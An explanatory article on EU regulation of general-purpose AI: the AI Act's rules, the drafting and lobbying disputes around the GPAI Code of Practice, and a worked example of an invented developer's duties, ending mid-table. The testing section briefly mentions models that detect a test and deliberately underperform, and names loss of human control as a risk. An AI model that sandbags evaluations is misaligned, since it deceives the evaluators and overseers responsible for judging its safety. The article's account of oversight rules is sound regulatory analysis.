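# How regulators set safety practices for general-purpose AI through codes, forums and standards bodies

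## Why regulators share the writing of AI safety rules

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The best-known examples are large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT. Governments want the developers of these models to look for severe risks and deal with them, but the relevant laws and agreements mostly give little detail. A statute may require a developer to evaluate its model without specifying which tests count, how often the developer must run them or who gets to see the results. Regulators commonly share these decisions with developers, academics, standards bodies and civil society (non-governmental organisations, unions, consumer groups and similar bodies that represent neither companies nor the state).

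These arrangements differ in how much legal force they have. Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules but has no legal duty to follow them, so a company that leaves the scheme breaks a promise at most. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), an article on the European Union's code for AI developers, quotes an EU definition of self-regulation that covers common rules, codes of conduct and voluntary agreements. Under co-regulation, the law sets a duty, and a text written with industry and others explains how to meet it. A company that stops following the text must still meet the duty another way.

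The EU has gone furthest with co-regulation of AI, through the AI Act, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. EU policymakers used to think codes of practice were too weak for European regulatory traditions. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, they changed their minds in the past decade.

Two legal definitions set the scope of the Act's rules for these models. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping, before they reach the market. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm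 to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the developer to everyone who builds on the model.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, object that the second definition ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. If an older or smaller model screens job applicants in a discriminatory way, the harm may be widespread and still not count as a systemic risk.

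### Why legislators leave the detail open

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. Rules for general-purpose models entered the text only late in the negotiations. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against subjecting these models to "un-tested norms". They asked instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which describes the final compromise fairly well. According to heise online's *AI regulation*, lawmakers judged a statute unsuited to so many kinds of models and problems, and left developers and the organisations that use the models to decide much of how to handle them. Gardhouse and colleagues add that formal standards would have taken too long for the Act's timetable, so a code of practice filled the gap.

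AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through long chains of actions with little human supervision, came into wide use after the Act's adoption, and its drafters had more static products in mind. Changing a statute to catch up is slow. Even the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant largely to simplify the rules, took eight months from the European Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to its entry into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). A code can in principle change faster, though the Commission has promised only to review its own code for general-purpose AI models at least every two years, with earlier updates possible.

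Regulators also know less than the companies they regulate. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, meaning those who develop a model and place it on the market. In late 2025 it had about 125 staff across six units, some of which promote AI and have no role in policing it. Gardhouse and colleagues compare this with METR, a private organisation that tests advanced models and employs 30 people on roughly one part of the problem, the risks from models acting autonomously. They also compare base pay for senior technical jobs, which is about $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office, $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute, and $241,000 to $422,000 at the European offices of leading AI companies. The company figures are rough because they come from salary-reporting websites, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. The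 European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), promise the AI Office "adequate resources" but specify no sum and leave the budget procedure unchanged.

Another reason is that there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, so legislators cannot set a limit as they can for speed. The draft European standard on accuracy, for example, gives metrics and methods but no level at which a system is accurate enough to sell. Under the EU's code for general-purpose models, providers should choose measures that are "appropriate" or reflect the "state of the art", and justify their choice. Even sorting products into the EU AI Act's legal categories is hard. In a 2023 exercise cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, the appliedAI Initiative's experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI. The exercise predates the final text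 of the Act, so the share may have changed.

### The capture objection

The main objection to sharing the work is capture, in which the regulated companies steer the rules to their own advantage. This can happen without bribery or even bad faith. A regulator who asks developers which tests are feasible is asking the people who would have to pay for them. Regulators consult companies partly because they lack expertise themselves, which also makes it hard for them to spot slanted advice.

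Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act is especially exposed to industry influence. EU product law has long relied on industry to help write technical standards, but in their view the Act places "unusually strong weight" on such texts compared with earlier frameworks. They say industry supplies most of the members of the committee that drafts European AI standards. Academics and civil society may join, but few have the money or even know that they can. The Act itself gives providers the main role in drafting codes of practice, with everyone else in a supporting role. The finished texts then leave providers wide discretion over how to comply. No authority has to approve an AI system before it goes on sale, so in most cases the company is the first to judge whether it has complied.

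Co-regulation is a more accurate term than self-regulation for this shared rule-writing, because the rules rest on a statutory duty that an authority can enforce. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, describes the EU AI Act's procedure for codes as "co-regulatory".

The paper's facts about who takes part are solid, but its comparison with earlier law is weaker because it points to the EU's 2008 framework for product rules without measuring how much weight industry texts carried there. The paper also cites an opinion article for the charge that large US developers enjoyed privileged access while experts were drafting the EU's code. Amin Oueslati co-wrote both the article and the paper, so the citation adds no independent support, though the charge may still be true.

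There are also reasons to doubt that companies captured the process. Providers are the only ones who have to carry out the duties, and they know best what their models can do, so some special access is hard to avoid. Independent experts, not companies, drafted the EU's code. The Commission has to judge whether a code is adequate and can write its own rules if it isn't. The code is also stricter than the Act in places. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves find that the Act does little to address malicious misuse of AI agents, while the code requires extensive measures against it. Access creates an opportunity for capture, but showing that capture happened requires evidence that the text changed in the companies' favor and that the public lost as a result.

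Relying on outside drafters also causes delay. The European Parliament and Council gave the late preparation of standards as one reason for amending the Act in 2026. The duties tied to those standards, which apply to "high-risk" systems such as software that sorts job applications, now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

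Whether a model falls under these rules depends mostly on how much computation went into training it. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the amount needed to train a model with one billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on a large dataset. The threshold is only indicative, since a model above it may be too specialised to count and one below it may be general enough to be covered.

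The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notice, the provider may argue that the model is less capable than its training computation would indicate. The extra duties end when the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that stays below 10^25 FLOP, and it must change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated.

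Most companies that adapt someone else's model fall outside the rules for providers. They become providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP of further training. The European Commission expects companies that pass this threshold to document only what they changed.

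Every provider owes four duties, which the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53* lists:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and hand it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

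The first two fall away for models under a free and open-source licence whose parameters are public, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Providers of models with systemic risk have additional duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse. The article covers each duty in only a sentence or two, and a company trying to comply would still not know how many tests to run.

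*Article 56* provides for codes of practice, which are voluntary documents that detail how providers can meet their legal duties. The AI Office may invite providers to help draft a code, while civil society, academia and others "may support the process". The Commission then assesses whether the code covers the duties, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. If no adequate code emerges, the Commission may impose common rules. The original Act also let the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU, without explaining what that would mean for companies that had not signed it. The 2026 amendments removed that power.

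The first such text is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") of July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55.

Harmonised standards, covered by Article 40, are an older EU tool than codes. The Commission requests a standard, and the European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write it. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes its reference, a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities who think the company has broken the law have to prove it. According to the European Commission, the standards now in preparation cover only high-risk systems. The Code therefore takes the place of a standard for general-purpose models, but its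 legal effect is weaker because following a code gives no presumption of conformity.

The Commission also appointed members to two advisory bodies, which it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Advisory Forum has 174 members from industry, academia and civil society, chosen from more than 700 applicants, and Article 67 requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. The Scientific Panel has 60 experts, who must be independent of any provider under Article 68. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* explains that Panel members, unlike Forum members, can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, and that a formal alert can lead the Commission to designate a model as posing such risks.

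The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Five instruments

Governments also collect voluntary pledges outside the Act's system. The European think tank interface (2025) contrasts the safety commitments developers made at the Seoul AI summit with the Act's binding requirements. In the EU's own AI Pact, companies volunteer to meet the Act's key obligations (European Commission, *AI Act*). The Commission also issues guidelines, which it writes alone after consulting. They bind nobody, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a company that reads the law differently should expect to defend its reading.

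| Instrument | Who writes it | Legal effect | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Governments and companies, by negotiation | None of its own | Criticism, but no legal penalty |
| Code of practice | In the case of the EU's Code, independent experts, with the AI Office organising and providers and others commenting | Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance | It must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance, and can expect more requests for information |
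| Guideline | The Commission, after consultation | Not binding, but the basis for the Commission's enforcement | No penalty for that alone, but a risk of enforcement if its own reading of the law is more lenient |
| Harmonised standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity, once the Official Journal carries the reference | It must prove compliance another way, without the presumption |
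| Statute | The European Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Binding | Fines, and possibly restriction or withdrawal of its model from the EU market |

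## How the EU code of practice was drafted

The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, nine months after the Act entered into force. On 30 July 2024 the AI Office invited organisations and experts to apply to take part. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined the first plenary, which the AI Office held online on 30 September. They included model providers, companies that build on the models, trade associations, civil society, copyright holders and academics. Member states followed the work through the AI Board, and public bodies from outside the EU could observe.

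Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, and the participants commented on it. The AI Office had picked the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. The best known were the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The thirteen split the work among four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, which concern every provider. The other three dealt only with models that carry systemic risk, and covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance, such as outside assessment and incident reporting. The AI Office organised the meetings and gave legal advice.

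For each draft, participants answered a written survey and discussed the text in online working-group meetings. The chairs also met the providers separately and reported back to everyone in a plenary. In the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), participants rated the text measure by measure. According to its introduction, the final Code would reflect the submissions "as far as possible".

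| Draft | Publication | Deadline for written feedback | Days to respond | Days from that deadline to the next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 | 21 |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 | 55 |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 | 102 |

The schedule was hard on both participants and chairs. Participants had to read the second draft over Christmas and New Year. The chairs had three weeks to work through 354 survey responses to the first draft and write the next one. They warned in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not got to them yet. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, complained of an "insane schedule" in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but thought the feedback process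 was working reasonably well. In his view, the drafts were becoming more specific and coherent and were correcting both excessive and inadequate demands.

The third draft came out about three weeks late, as Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported. The chairs then worked on the final version for more than three months without publishing another draft. The Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline and about three weeks before providers' duties took effect.

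### External evaluation

The think tank interface describes mandatory third-party assessment before a model's release as arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting process. Outside assessors would test the model for harmful behaviour and review how the provider manages risk.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have committed signatories to ensuring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office or suitable third parties. It listed no exemptions, but the chairs left "sufficient" undefined and asked, in a box of open questions, when such testing might be "counterproductive or unnecessary".

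The second draft was more detailed and narrower. It would have required a provider to use outside assessors only if the provider could not show that its model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A provider that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could use its own staff and explain why.

In a note, the chairs reported that providers had objected that there were still few qualified assessors and that the measure could become a "de facto pre-approval regime", while other participants had asked for mandatory testing before release. In response, the chairs specified when outside assessment was needed. They also made two clarifications that addressed only the providers' concern about pre-approval: providers could disagree with the assessors' recommendations, and the results were due only at the time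 of release.

By contrast, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made outside assessment the default "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the draft as a whole had become much weaker but welcomed this change because it would make it harder for providers to exempt themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, also welcomed the change in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), but pointed out that assessors would have to examine only the risks the provider had chosen and would not have to look for any it had missed.

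The final rule, in an appendix to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires independent evaluators to test the model, with two exemptions. These cover models that are at least as safe as a suitable reference model, and providers that looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The requirement stayed in the code despite heavy opposition from industry. It is narrower than in the third draft, though, which had outsiders assess the model's systemic risks more broadly instead of only evaluating the model.

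Some in industry had asked for something close to that. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper on the second draft in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to mandatory third-party risk assessments because they could expose intellectual property and cause bottlenecks, and recommends preferring independent testing. Companies that wanted no obligation did not get their way, but those worried about the breadth of the assessment got part of what they wanted.

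### Discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights

The first draft listed six risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale "illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". The last echoes a recital in the Act's preamble. The draft allowed, but did not require, signatories to identify "further systemic risks", such as mass surveillance.

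The second draft kept discrimination on the mandatory list but added exceptions for lawful expression and for intentional misuse of a model. The chairs also added a separate list of risks that signatories only had to consider, including privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

The third draft moved discrimination to the optional list. A provider would have to consider it if it was reasonably foreseeable, and assess it further only if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The drafters explained that the remaining risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the EU's data protection regulation, the Digital Services Act for online platforms and the Digital Markets Act for the largest technology companies.

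Google and Microsoft had both asked for this change, in identical wording, in papers they sent to member states, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. Civil society organisations wanted the opposite and protested in an open letter to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. Eight current and former MEPs also wrote to her of their "great concern". Providers did not all support the new list either. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, had already questioned the risks that remained mandatory when they appeared in the first draft, and its *EU AI Act* criticises them.

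The drafters could defend excluding discrimination by pointing to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Weak AI systems discriminate too, so discrimination arguably doesn't qualify. CDT replies that the most advanced models also have the widest reach, so they spread existing harms further. It cites research in which larger models processed African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that pattern is common, discrimination can get worse as capabilities grow, and a general exclusion is hard to justify.

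CDT's argument that other laws do not fill the gap is more convincing. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many model providers run neither. The Digital Markets Act does not require an assessment of fundamental-rights risks. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems bind the company that builds, say, a recruitment tool, but that company usually cannot redesign the underlying model. The drafters' definition may be legally correct, but their claim that other laws deal with these risks better looks weak.

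The final text is a compromise. It requires every signatory to assess four named risks, which do not include discrimination, but risks to fundamental rights are among the broad types that signatories must consider when they look for other risks. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final version.

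### Copyright, indicators and publication

The third draft also came closer to the companies' position on copyright. In the second draft, signatories had to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that this would reverse the burden of proof. The industry paper in the German lobby register contains a specific request to limit due diligence to "reasonable efforts". In the third draft, signatories would "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such datasets. The third draft also replaced a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model with a commitment to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

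The European Writers' Council, which represents authors, had instead pressed for developers to name every copyrighted work they had used in training, since authors otherwise cannot tell whether they have grounds to complain.

The wording closely matches the industry paper, though "reasonable efforts" is a stock legal phrase and the first draft already contained "reasonable measures" against using pirated material. The companies didn't get everything they wanted. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, said the final provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs were worse than before.

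The second draft contained performance indicators with measurable targets, such as the share of identified risks for which a provider had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. One objection in the industry paper was that such indicators would create perverse incentives and distract from real safety work. The chairs dropped all of them from the third draft, explaining only that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Without the indicators, outsiders will find it harder to compare companies' compliance.

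The first draft would also have required signatories to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models, with sensitive passages removed. Under the third draft, they would have had to publish information only where this was necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risks. CDT objected that non-disclosure had become the default. The industry paper had called for less public disclosure, on the grounds that disclosure endangered security and trade secrets.

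### The dispute over access

The chairs held their first workshop for providers on 23 October 2024, three weeks before they published any draft, and scheduled a fourth round for late March 2025. The Commission justified the workshops on the grounds that providers were the "main addressees" of the Code. The main process was open to about 1,000 participants, but the workshops also gave a few dozen companies a much smaller forum.

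At the end of April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl published an investigation into the drafting of the code, based on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous. They found that 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported list of workshop invitees. About 350 other organisations could not attend the workshops and, according to the investigators' sources, never received the minutes they had been promised.

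In the large meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, but according to the sources it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, and reacted to speakers with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

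In March 2025 the Commission announced that the chairs planned a separate workshop for civil society (the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025)). It took place after the third draft, and Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said the organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible. Many civil society groups had one or two people following the entire process, so they would have struggled to keep up with the companies' policy teams even under identical rules.

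The Commission rejected the findings. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim about the same channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, which includes workshops for providers only. The Commission would have done better to defend this separate access openly, since the Act itself gives providers the main role in drafting.

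Google also complained about access, telling the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but headcount is a poor measure of influence when one group also meets the drafters separately.

The investigation is useful evidence about access because several of its findings are specific and the Commission's own pages confirm the separate workshops. But it is a campaign document, and it was published before the final text. It collects examples in which the companies got what they asked for and doesn't count the requests that failed. It describes the third draft as a general retreat without mentioning that outside assessment had become harder to avoid. According to the investigation, the second draft also "introduced a split" between mandatory and optional risks, but the first draft already had one,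 with looser wording on the optional risks.

A second charge concerns the last months of drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote on 30 June that the Commission was holding bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and had given them exclusive access to the latest version of the text. The article gives no source for this, but the charge is more credible because Paul Nemitz had retired from a senior post at the Commission that year. A group of MEPs later made a similar complaint, writing that the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes, while most providers "reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

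### The consultancies

The AI Office had also hired outside help under a contract with the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to companies that the Code would cover. Microsoft had selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant Copilot, and gave the consultancy a "Partner of the Year" award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which works with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. CEPS's corporate members, which pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, include the big technology companies.

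In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Their earlier report is more cautious in places. It quotes Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, who said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a problem democratically.

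How much this mattered depends on what the contractors did. Insiders said the contractors mostly organised meetings and handled communications, which left them little room to shape the rules. But they also reviewed or summarised written feedback before it reached the drafters. Someone condensing hundreds of submissions can easily make an objection look weaker or less common than it was, though nobody has produced an example of this.

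The Commission did not answer the campaigners' questions before they published. Wavestone cited customer privacy, while Intellera and CEPS did not respond. The complaint has had no visible result. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* describes three ongoing inquiries into AI by the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, none of which concerns the consultancies.

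### The companies' complaint that the drafts went beyond the law

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft told member states that its requirements exceeded the Act. The industry paper in the German lobby register also accuses the drafters of reviving ideas that legislators had debated and rejected. In April 2025, the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

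The companies' objection about external evaluation had merit, because Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not specify who must do it. The chairs relied on Recital 114, which refers to internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". Recitals help to interpret a law but do not create duties of their own. The chairs could reply that a company that disagrees can show compliance another way, which is a good answer if the alternatives are realistic.

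In October 2025 the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudswoman that the Code excuses providers from giving data on energy consumption when the data are missing, although the AI Act contains no such exemption (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). She opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*.

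The Commission tried to reassure the companies. Virkkunen promised in February 2025 that the Code would not create "any extra burden". When the final text was published, she said that stakeholders had helped design it and that it was "aligned with their needs". CCIA Europe still found the Code too prescriptive and broader than the Act.

### Access and effect on the text

Providers clearly had better access than anyone else, but it is much harder to show what they gained from it, because a change that a company requested may have had other causes. The best evidence of an effect is the chairs' own note on external assessment in the second draft, where they recorded the providers' objections and described the changes they had made in response. The next draft reversed some of those changes.

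Google and Microsoft had asked for the change on discrimination before it appeared in the third draft. But the chairs gave a legal reason for it, which the Act's definition supports at least in part, so they might have reached the same conclusion without the lobbying. The changes on copyright and indicators also matched what companies had requested, and the chairs explained them less fully.

Companies could also exert pressure outside the meetings, since the Code is voluntary and would look like a failure if the main providers refused to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that EU officials had come to measure success by signatures, which let companies bargain by threatening not to sign. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give the companies "enough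 to get them to sign". If that is right, equal access to the meetings would not have removed the companies' main advantage. The Commission could counter this pressure by imposing common rules instead, but that would have meant more delay and an open conflict with the US government.

The chairs responsible for the safety chapter called it the best framework of its kind in the world, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but did not say which trade-offs they meant.

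The evidence is thinnest for the period after 30 March 2025. The chairs published no intermediate draft and no note on who had asked for which change. MEPs alleged that last-minute changes had removed public transparency measures and weakened risk assessment and mitigation. To test that claim, outsiders would need the versions that circulated between April and July and the records of the Commission's meetings with providers.

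## What the EU code asks of developers

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of general-purpose models, and each contains one commitment. The safety and security chapter contains ten and applies only to providers whose models carry systemic risk. Its chairs assumed while drafting that it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced models.

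The transparency chapter provides a form for the technical documentation that Article 53 requires. The AI Office may also request this information on behalf of a national authority, but only when that authority strictly needs it, for example to check a recruitment tool built on another company's model. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* shows that the chapter keeps the Act's exemption for free and open-source models without systemic risk. Models with systemic risk need further documentation, which the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* leaves to the safety chapter.

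The copyright chapter covers the copyright policy that Article 53 requires of every provider. EU law lets companies copy works to mine them for data unless the rightsholder has opted out. Signatories commit to write and carry out this policy, and to use state-of-the-art technology to detect and respect opt-outs. According to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (2025), the measures should be proportionate to the provider's size.

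According to the Code's objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory that keeps every commitment may still have broken the law.

In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models. The chapter is also by far the most demanding of the three.

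### An invented company and its deadlines

Suppose a company called Tarnbeck is training a large language model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. On 1 March 2027 its engineers realise the training run will pass the threshold for systemic risk. Early tests suggest the finished model could help with serious cyberattacks, because it finds flaws in unfamiliar software and writes working programs to exploit them. Tarnbeck has signed the Code and plans to release the model on 1 September. On 10 November it learns that criminals have used the model to break into a software supplier's network, and it resolves the incident on 20 December.

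| Event | What Tarnbeck must do | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| It learns that training will exceed 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission within two weeks (a duty under the Act itself) | 15 March 2027 |
| It notifies the Commission | Approve a safety framework within four weeks, and at least two weeks before release | 12 April |
| It approves the framework | Give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days | 19 April |
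| It releases the model | Give the AI Office a full report on the model | 1 September, or 22 September with an interim report |
| It learns of the break-in | Send an initial incident report within five days | 15 November |
| The incident remains unresolved | Send an update at least every four weeks | 13 December |
| It resolves the incident | Send a final report within 60 days | 18 February 2028 |
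| Six months pass after the report on the model | Update that report, if the model is still among its most capable | 1 March 2028 |

The dates assume that Tarnbeck uses all the time it has. It gets the later September date only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

### Writing the framework and identifying risks

Tarnbeck must first write the framework, a document on how it will assess and reduce systemic risks across its models. The company has to define levels of risk, which the Code calls tiers, and outline the protections each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate. If governments or other outsiders have a say in whether Tarnbeck goes ahead with a model, the framework must describe how.

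The framework also sets the points during development at which Tarnbeck will run quick, often automated tests. Tarnbeck might run them each time the training computation doubles, or before more employees get access to the model. The Code lets the company choose these points but requires it to justify them. The framework takes effect once it has passed Tarnbeck's own governance procedures. The AI Office receives a copy but does not have to approve it.

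At least every 12 months after release, Tarnbeck must review whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is still adequate. The review must list any breaches and the reasons for them. Tarnbeck must do the review sooner if something, such as a serious incident with a rival's similar model, suggests that the framework no longer works.

Signatories must next identify the risks that their particular model poses. Every signatory has to examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Tarnbeck would therefore have to examine cyberattacks even if its model had seemed harmless in early tests. The Code describes this risk as enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", for example by making them much easier for malicious actors or greatly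 increasing the damage they can do.

Tarnbeck must also search for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types that include risks to public health and to fundamental rights. It has more freedom here because it decides which risks meet the Act's definition. Tarnbeck would probably exclude a privacy risk that weaker models pose to the same degree.

For each remaining risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one, a criminal gang without skilled programmers might use the model to find flaws in hospital software. In another, experienced hackers might use it to attack hundreds of companies at once instead of a handful. The Code calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, and Tarnbeck decides what counts as appropriate.

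### Testing the model

For each risk, Tarnbeck then looks at past attacks and at what competing models can do, tests its own model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical".

Under the Code, Tarnbeck's testers have to draw out the model's full abilities, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. For the hospital scenario, they must be at least as good at getting results from the model as the criminals would be, including by adding software tools and training the model further. They should have a version with as few safeguards as possible, and they must reduce the risk that the model detects a test and deliberately underperforms. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

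Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless one of the two exemptions that survived the drafting applies. One exemption covers models that are at least as safe as a reference model. Tarnbeck cannot use it for cyberattacks, because its model scores higher there than earlier ones. But the exemption applies risk by risk, so the company might not need outside testers for manipulation. The reference may be a model from before July 2025 that never went through the Code's assessment, provided that Tarnbeck knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This saves work, but it also treats older models as acceptably safe unless there is reason to think otherwise.

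The exemption for companies that find no qualified evaluator requires a real search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. If Tarnbeck used the exemption, it would have to allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision. How often companies fail to find an evaluator will depend on what counts as qualified. The AI Office describes a workshop on that question in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

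Testing continues after release. Tarnbeck has to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the reference-model exemption applies. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These requirements give researchers more protection than they would have if access were at the company's discretion.

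### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Tarnbeck may go ahead only if it determines that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. For the four mandatory risks, it must base this decision on measurable tiers that it defines by what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level.

Its tiers for cyberattacks might look like this:

| Tier | What the model can do | Protection Tarnbeck has chosen |
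|---|---|---|
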